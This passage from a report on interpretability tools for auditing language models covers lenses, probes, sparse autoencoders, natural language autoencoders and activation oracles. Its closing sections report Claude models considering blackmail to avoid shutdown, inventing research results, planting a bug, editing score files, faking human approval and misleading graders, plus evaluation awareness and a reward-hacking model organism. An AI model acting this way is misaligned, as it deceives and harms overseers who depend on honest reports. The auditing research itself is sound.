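The exchange worked far better for countries than for months, animals or number words. It made the expected answer rank first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 trials with countries and none of those with number words. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total to 101. The exchange failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the reading. The model may handle small numbers somewhere outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't line up with the directions for the number words.

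The most demanding test used a representation of the middle step that didn't depend on the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that implied the same middle step in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the other middle steps. They split the result into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of the variation, and the much larger part outside it. Across 90 prompts, swapping the small part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the large part changed it 28% of the time. When they swapped the large part but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the answer changed 6% of the time, so most of the large part's effect had come from putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

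An exchange of this kind gives an auditor much better evidence of what caused an act than a list of words does. But three in ten exchanges on Sonnet 4.5 failed, even on prompts chosen to have one clear middle step, so the auditor would have to run the test on the case in question rather than rely on the average.

### What the model can do without it

Much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight short passages without naming the language they were in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the words of the question. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers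 had slipped in. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about as often in all of these tasks, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model was using it.

In other cases, the lens did not show information the model was using. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings while it did this. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long a line was, and editing them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not change where the model broke its lines.

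To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb the model's reasoning without simply stopping it from saying the answer. About 25 directions are typically active, so the procedure usually removes only part of the J-space, though Anthropic describes it as deleting the J-space "entirely".

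They tested the edited Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even with directions removed over the widest band of layers, it did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and picking the odd one out. Its score fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step. It also did worse than an unedited Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets.

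The most important result for the argument about written reasoning came from school mathematics problems, which the edited model handled much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that when the model writes the steps down, it doesn't need to hold them in the J-space. A chain of thought is therefore likely to be most informative when the model has room to write, and a J-lens reading when it has to decide before writing anything.

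Which tasks the edit harms isn't always intuitive. It hurt performance on trivia questions, even though they look like simple recall, but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

### Where it works and how much it holds

The paper numbers Claude's layers on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of how many there are, and places the useful J-lens readings from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readings are noise, and later ones are predictions of the next word. In a model with 36 layers, the useful range would be layers 14 to 33. Within this range, the same concept often stays near the top of the readings over several neighbouring positions in the text, as one would expect if the model were still representing that topic.

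All these measurements use the J-lens, so the early layers could seem quiet only because the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. As they changed the blend, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model does change at that depth, although this doesn't prove that the earlier layers contain nothing a person could put into words.

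The 25 or so active directions amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another experiment, Claude read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had already read were present at any point across the whole band of layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. After it had read only "shark", its readings already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". An auditor should therefore be careful with single words, since an alarming word could appear in a reading just because it is related to something in the text, as "submarine" is to "shark".

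The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Variance measures how much the numbers differ from one activation to another. *J-Space* warns against reading the figure as a tenth of the model's dimensions or of its information. Much of the remaining variance seems to come from routine work such as keeping track of syntax. In an audit, a J-lens reading would therefore leave most of an activation undescribed, even if the part it describes strongly influences multi-step reasoning.

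The readings at least take little compute. Scoring the full vocabulary for one activation from gpt-oss-120b would take about 590 million multiplications. Reading all 36 layers at one position would take about 21 billion, roughly four times as many as the model needs to produce a token. To measure how strongly one chosen word is present, an auditor can multiply the activation by that word's direction, which takes only 2,880 multiplications. This makes it practical to search the millions of activations behind a long transcript for a short list of words, then read the places that stand out.

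### Single words, and lenses that came later

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can directly identify only concepts that have a one-token name. When the unstated middle step was photosynthesis, its closest output was the fragment "phot". "Prompt injection", the name for commands hidden in material that a model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Some ideas may have no convenient name and appear weakly across many words.

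Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. The researchers then computed a direction for each word from the model's activations at the end of its passages. When they swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven in a question about the composer of Swan Lake, the model changed the nationality it gave from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the model's answer. The oracle lens produces whole phrases, but it requires training two additional models.

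The J-lens produces a list of words without showing how the model connects them, and this would be true even if its vocabulary were perfect. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or from one that is rejecting eight as the wrong number. In some places the top words make no apparent sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these words are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise. They also decline to claim that every sophisticated plan would have to appear in the J-space.

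Outside researchers have had mixed results with the J-lens on other models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims held on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

Two later lenses keep the idea but compute the matrix differently. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* is based on the suspicion that errors build up as backpropagation moves down from the last layer, making the matrices for the earliest layers the least accurate. The R-lens simplifies the calculation at a few troublesome steps. For example, normalisation divides a list of numbers by its overall size, which changes when any number in the list changes, but the R-lens treats that size as fixed. It makes similar simplifications inside the MLP blocks. None of these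 simplifications affects what the model does.

The R-lens gave much clearer readings in early layers than the J-lens. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only in layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below a thousand other words. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, and it improved most on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is one of the models that keep several lists at each position, and the method worked on it after one more adjustment, which held fixed how those lists mix.

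When the R-lens finds "Japan" in layer 2, this could be little more than an association with "sushi", so the researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction for the middle step and counted how many more answers went wrong. Removing the R-lens direction caused many more errors than removing the J-lens direction on nearly every model, though two of the smaller ones were exceptions when the edit covered only the first half of the layers. The J-lens therefore misses at least some of what the model computes in its early layers. The gain for an audit may be modest, because most concepts that the R-lens finds early also appear later, where the J-lens can find them. The R-lens should help most when an auditor wants to follow a computation from its beginning.

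Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address a different weakness of the J-lens, which gives every position in the sample texts equal weight even though some are so noisy that they spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also adopts the changes from the R-lens and filters out words that tend to turn up for no reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the J-lens. In their tests, it revealed unstated middle steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

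## How probes, learned features and written explanations read activations

A lens ranks every word in a model's vocabulary, but auditors often have one question about an activation, such as whether the model has recognised a request as harmful. They can answer it with a linear probe, a very small classifier that is trained on examples people have labelled and gives a single score.

### Linear probes

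To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers collect prompts, label each one as harmful or harmless, run the model on them and save an activation from each. The probe gives an activation h the score

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and w·h combines the two lists as a lens does when it scores a word. The probe then adds the constant b. Training converts the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

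−ln p for a harmful prompt, or −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one

The activation in the two-number model was (0.2, 2). If w = (0.5, 2) and b = −3, its score is 0.1 + 4 − 3 = 1.1, and p is 75%. The loss is 0.29 if the prompt was harmful and 1.39 if it was harmless, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a confident correct answer does.

Someone then has to choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm. Suppose that 100 out of a million prompts are harmful. The scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0, those of harmful prompts follow one centred on 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The same probe then gives very different results at different thresholds:

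| Alarm threshold | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 7 | 66,800 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 32 |

The lowest threshold misses few harmful prompts but produces about 700 false alarms for every harmful prompt it catches. Only a better probe can reduce both misses and false alarms. If the harmful prompts' scores centred on 6, a threshold of 4 would catch about 98 of them with the same 32 false alarms.

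A probe takes little enough computation to run on every token a model processes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company uses activation probes in its internal monitoring. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes it built for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without properly doing the task.

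Probes can work well even on unfamiliar prompts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe for harmful requests on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The probe was nearly perfect when they tested it on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of these prompts included jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse) that the probe had not seen in training. Others only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

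A probe can also learn to detect the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues' harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets, and they noticed that the two sets were formatted differently, for example in whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well just by detecting the brackets, so they made the formatting uniform before training.

Like the J-lens readings of the word "Spanish", a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of a model that assesses job applications. A probe might show that the model can identify an applicant's gender, but not whether gender affects its decisions.

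The main limitation for an audit is that somebody has to think of the property and find examples of it. The examples don't always have to show the exact fault, though. Anthropic trained probes to look for sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor, using small, generic datasets that contained nothing specific to those models. But the researchers still had to decide to look for hidden defection.

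### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its own list of properties from unlabelled activations. The method relies on the hypothesis of superposition, that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at any one time. If this is right, it should be possible to work out from many activations which directions they are made of.

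The SAE first turns an activation h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction called a feature, and each number in z gives the strength of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant lists to minimise

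‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second term penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an SAE has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild it exactly from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of the third feature alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the option with the lower penalty. Researchers hope that a direction which often explains an activation by itself stands for something the model represents. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

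In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each activation at that layer has 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 features. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single A100, an AI processor.

The J-space also describes an activation as a sum of a few directions, but each of its directions corresponds to a word. SAE features come without names, so someone has to label them. The usual method is to collect passages in which a feature is strongly active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. If a feature responded to "cobweb", "tarantula" and "eight-legged", the label might be "spiders".

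Chanin (2026) describes the standard test of these labels in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One language model writes labels for a random sample of features. A second model sees only a label and predicts whether the feature will be active in new passages. The average score can mislead because it counts every feature equally. If 1% of the features had no clear meaning but made up half of those active at a typical position, the average would hardly fall, yet half of a typical reading would be useless. Smith and colleagues therefore explored giving more weight to features that are active more often.

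### Google DeepMind's negative results and later tests

Smith and colleagues trained their probe for harmful requests as part of a test of SAEs. They expected SAEs to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts such as the brackets.

Instead, a probe that used the best single feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of this gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful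 requests.

SAEs helped the researchers find the formatting differences between their datasets, though they thought they could probably have found these without SAEs given more time. They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They also speculated that the field had overinvested in SAEs, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious model behaviour.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even with a perfect SAE, a probe that depends on a few clear concepts might not generalise better than one that uses all the information in the activations. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model's concept might differ slightly from the researchers' idea of harmful intent. An SAE that found the model's own concept would then do worse in this experiment, even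 though that concept might be more useful for predicting what the model does.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a close second place would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. This is a convincing reason to choose an ordinary probe when an auditor already knows the property and has a few thousand examples. But the experiment provides much less evidence about whether SAEs can suggest properties that nobody had thought of, which is the main reason to build one.

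Other comparisons have been mixed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports better results from SAE features than from raw activations when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Smith and colleagues tried this too and gained little. They suggest that in their task the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's message, so searching the whole text added less.

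Two studies from 2026 raise a more basic doubt, about whether researchers can tell a good SAE from a bad one. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many each SAE found. In their more realistic setup, some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were common ones. This should worry auditors, because a rare failure may involve a concept that is also rare.

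They then trained SAEs on activations from real models while keeping part of each SAE random. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, they could turn by up to 37 degrees from those values. On the label test, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted edits, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. The 37-degree limit allows more freedom than "random" suggests, but a good score on these tests is still weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

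Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and found that two of its measures could fall as an SAE received more training. Chanin could confidently distinguish four similar SAEs on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. Researchers who pick the SAE with the highest score may therefore often be picking one that scored highest by chance. If they rely on reconstruction, they could choose an SAE that rebuilds activations well but misses most of the underlying directions, as in the artificial data.

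### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose, whereas an SAE can describe it only as a weighted list of the SAE's own features. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

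The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation. The activation replaces one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, usually as four or five short passages.

The second model, the reconstructor, sees only this explanation. It contains the layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a trained step that outputs a list of numbers. The aim is for this list to match the original activation. If z now stands for the explanation and ĥ for the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

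‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over many activations h and the explanations z that the verbalizer writes for them.

The reconstructor trains by supervised learning, with the explanation as input and the original activation as the correct answer. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. In the version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. Those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards, and training makes them more likely. Both models update at every step, so the verbalizer learns to write explanations that the reconstructor can use while the reconstructor learns to interpret them.

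Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one explanation, a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It produces (1, 0) from another, a squared error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Training favours the first explanation, even if it mentions a king who appears nowhere in the text and the second is entirely true. The reconstruction objective does not reward truth, or even readable English. In some early experiments, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction continued to improve.

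Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the explanations readable mainly through the initial training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. During reinforcement learning, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in its choice of words. An NLA therefore begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what another model represents. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of Claude's summaries persists through later training.

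They measure reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained. A system that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Scores were typically 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much training.

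Reconstruction can improve without the explanation becoming more informative, so the researchers also ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, such as information about a user's occupation or gender. Scores on all five improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers expect that a language model given the original text would do well on all five tests, so the scores show that the NLAs improved but not that an NLA is needed to get this information.

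They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. If the explanations carried hidden information in their word order or exact phrasing, rewriting them should make the reconstructor do much worse. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. This is good evidence that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer also could not copy out everything the model had read, because the activations came from texts longer than the explanations could be.

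Other qualities did not improve. The writing got steadily worse during training, and the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat.

Because the reconstructor turns words into activations, researchers can edit an activation by editing its explanation. In one example, the explanation showed that Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

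NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. Reading one activation means generating about 500 tokens, so reading a single layer of a million-token transcript would take about 500 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor with a longer agent transcript would have to choose which parts to read, perhaps using a probe or a J-lens search.

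### Activation oracles

With an NLA, the auditor has to hope that the explanation mentions the matter of interest. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted an activation v by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

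The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers all arrive at a similar strength.

They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels and can use any text. Training took 10 processor-hours on H100s for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 on H200s, a newer processor, for one with 70 billion.

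The researchers then tried the oracles on models that others had trained to keep a secret. In one test, a model gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. The oracles did this without having seen activations from models trained to keep secrets. But on the hidden-instruction test, a black-box method beat the oracle by having the model complete a user message that began with words such as "The secret is".

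An oracle answers even when it has little to go on, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Its answer may also come from its own reasoning rather than from the activations it reads. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's. A linear probe is less likely to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

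Later work found this problem in practice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that when a model read a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle could not identify what had confused the model. When asked about topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle relied mostly on its own training. It did better on tasks closer to that training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that improved training examples modestly reduced vague and invented answers.

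An oracle's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted test scores by about 10% in either direction. They give more weight to something an NLA mentions unprompted than to an oracle's answer, because a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle is still more convenient than an NLA for an auditor with a specific suspicion, and it doesn't require collecting labels as a new probe would.

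### The tools compared

The building costs below are for models of different sizes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Tool | Needs in advance | Returns | Can it find something nobody thought to look for? | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Only the model's weights | A ranked list of words | Yes, if it has a one-token name | None |
| Tuned lens | Sample texts and the model's own predictions | A ranked list of likely next words | Sometimes, but it tends to skip to the answer | Training one small translator per layer |
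| J-lens | About 1,000 short passages; as few as ten can work | A ranked list of words the model is disposed to say | Yes, if it has a one-token name | One round of gradient calculations per model |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one property | One score | No | Very little computing, plus the work of labelling |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hundreds of millions of tokens of text, then labels for the features | A list of active features and their strengths | Yes, if the SAE has learned a feature for it and the label is right | About 12 A100-hours for one layer of a 2-billion-weight model |
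| Natural language autoencoder | Sample texts and written summaries to start from | A few short passages of prose | Yes, if the explanation mentions it | 576 H100-hours for a 27-billion-weight model, after the initial training |
| Activation oracle | About a million training examples | An answer to a question | Only if a broad question happens to bring it up | 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-weight model |

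## What readings of the middle layers have added to audits

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail. Claude works as an assistant with access to a company's email, where it reads that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and an auditor who saw only that result could reasonably have counted it in the model's favour.

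*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, before Sonnet had written anything, the J-lens readings included "leverage" and "scandal" as it processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it processed the text about the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early in the prompt. Sonnet might therefore have refused because it was disposed against blackmail or because it had classified the scenario as a test.

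### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by removing the signs of suspicion from the model as it ran. They picked 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", and removed their J-lens directions from the middle layers at every position in the text. They then ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Without the edit, Sonnet called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 71% of runs. With the edit, it did so in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

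If the edit had no effect on blackmail, all 13 attempts would occur in the edited runs in only about 1 in 10,000 such experiments. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, and they aren't, because they reuse the same six prompts. The effect is probably real anyway.

By the rule of three, 180 runs without blackmail imply a rate below about 1.7%, but only in situations where Sonnet is free to suspect a test. Applying that figure to real offices assumes that Sonnet would find them just as suspicious as the test scenario. The edited model's 7% isn't an estimate for real offices either, since no customer uses that model.

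One objection is that a J-lens direction is, by construction, a disposition to say a word. Removing it may stop the model from writing "fake" or "scenario" even if the model still represents the situation as a test. The fall from 71% to 3% would then partly reflect the loss of these words. The edit did not directly remove the word "test", which partly answers this objection, because Sonnet's unedited reasoning typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". But the edit did remove "testing", and the directions for the two words probably overlap, so it may have suppressed both.

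The rise in blackmail is harder to dismiss, because even if the edit only kept Sonnet from writing down its suspicion, the model's restraint in some runs depended on writing it down. Still, the edited model refused in the great majority of runs, and it wrote in its reasoning that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation. The experiment therefore supports the limited causal claim that suspicion of a test was one reason Sonnet refrained from blackmail.

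### What Claude noticed without mentioning it

In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor invited the model to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus looked for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and deploying unsafe models. Opus ignored them and described research progress it had made up. From the transcript alone, Opus appears to be hiding bad news about its developer.

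The J-lens readings inside the invented results were mostly words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". They suggest that Opus left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection. When the user asked whether Opus had seen the results, the readings included "honest" and "disclosure". This explanation is more convincing than a cover-up, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test it with an edit, which they had done in the blackmail case. It also doesn't excuse the invented progress.

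The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release provided several further cases. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readings of its middle layers included "panic" at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, it raised a performance score by editing the score file, and the readings included "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In a third, it had a second AI agent approve its action and then passed this off as a person's approval, while the readings included "fake" and "fraud".

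The transcripts already show that Opus did these things, so nobody needed the lens to find the problem. The readings add evidence that the model represented its actions as fraudulent at the time, which makes an honest mistake less likely. But "fake" might well also appear during harmless work, such as filling a test database with fake names. An auditor would need to know how often the word turns up in innocent work to judge how strong this evidence is.

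In another case, a tool gave Opus a wrong value, and the model reported the right one without mentioning the difference. The word "hiding" appeared in the J-lens readings before the tool returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. The word "secret" appeared as soon as the wrong value arrived.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on what looks like the same kind of scenario. The right answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, a rigged tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. The explanations mentioned deception only when Opus gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the mismatch, without having planned to deceive anyone.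 They also used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output, and it too showed the model relying more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

An auditor who had only the J-lens words "hiding" and "secret" might have reported a plan to deceive. The NLA and the attribution graph give a less alarming account, which points to a different fix.

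### Written explanations as leads

The best evidence that readings can help an auditor find a cause comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example, the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

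Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which Opus switched to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the new language well before the switch and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. Opus seemed to represent the user's first language as actually being Russian, Korean or another language. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses untranslated, then searched for such examples and found them.

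The faulty examples were found in the training data, which exist independently of the NLA, so they confirm its explanations more strongly than another reading of the same activations could. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stopped. Even so, the researchers used the explanations to find a specific defect that they could repair.

Other leads concern how a model expects people to grade its work. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (small programs that automate a task) but used one anyway. It also added a variable named "No_macro_used" to its code and set it to true. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, though a person reading the code would probably suspect the same.

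In a simpler experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, then used the edit to steer the model at a single token, as they had with the couplet about the rabbit. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence of what caused the behaviour in that setting. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment.

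### Counting the suspicions that Claude doesn't state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure evaluation awareness. They picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated an explanation for each token. If a grader found a clear reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations, they counted the whole transcript as aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those 10, Opus's responses contained no stated suspicion of a test.

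Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

The measure is sensitive to errors because it counts a transcript as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would wrongly mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The low rate in real conversations suggests that such errors are rarer than that on ordinary text. Benchmark questions are harder to judge, since an explanation may mention an exam simply because the text looks like one. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time, but this only confirms that the grader read the explanations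 correctly, not that the explanations reflect what Opus believed.

They therefore made changes that should make Opus more or less likely to suspect a test. When they pushed its activations towards or away from evaluation awareness, the measured rate of awareness rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate in Opus's written reasoning, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where Opus stated its suspicion.

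The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that Opus was 26% sure of being in a test, or that its suspicion changed what it did. Audit designers can still use the comparison to find which tests need to be more realistic, including tests where the written reasoning shows no sign of suspicion.

### Models with a planted flaw

With a model organism, researchers can check whether a reading points to the flaw they planted, but they can't look up what Claude actually suspected during a test.

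MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained one such model on synthetic documents that described ways of cheating. The model then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training fixed its behaviour in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues compared versions saved after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none of them.

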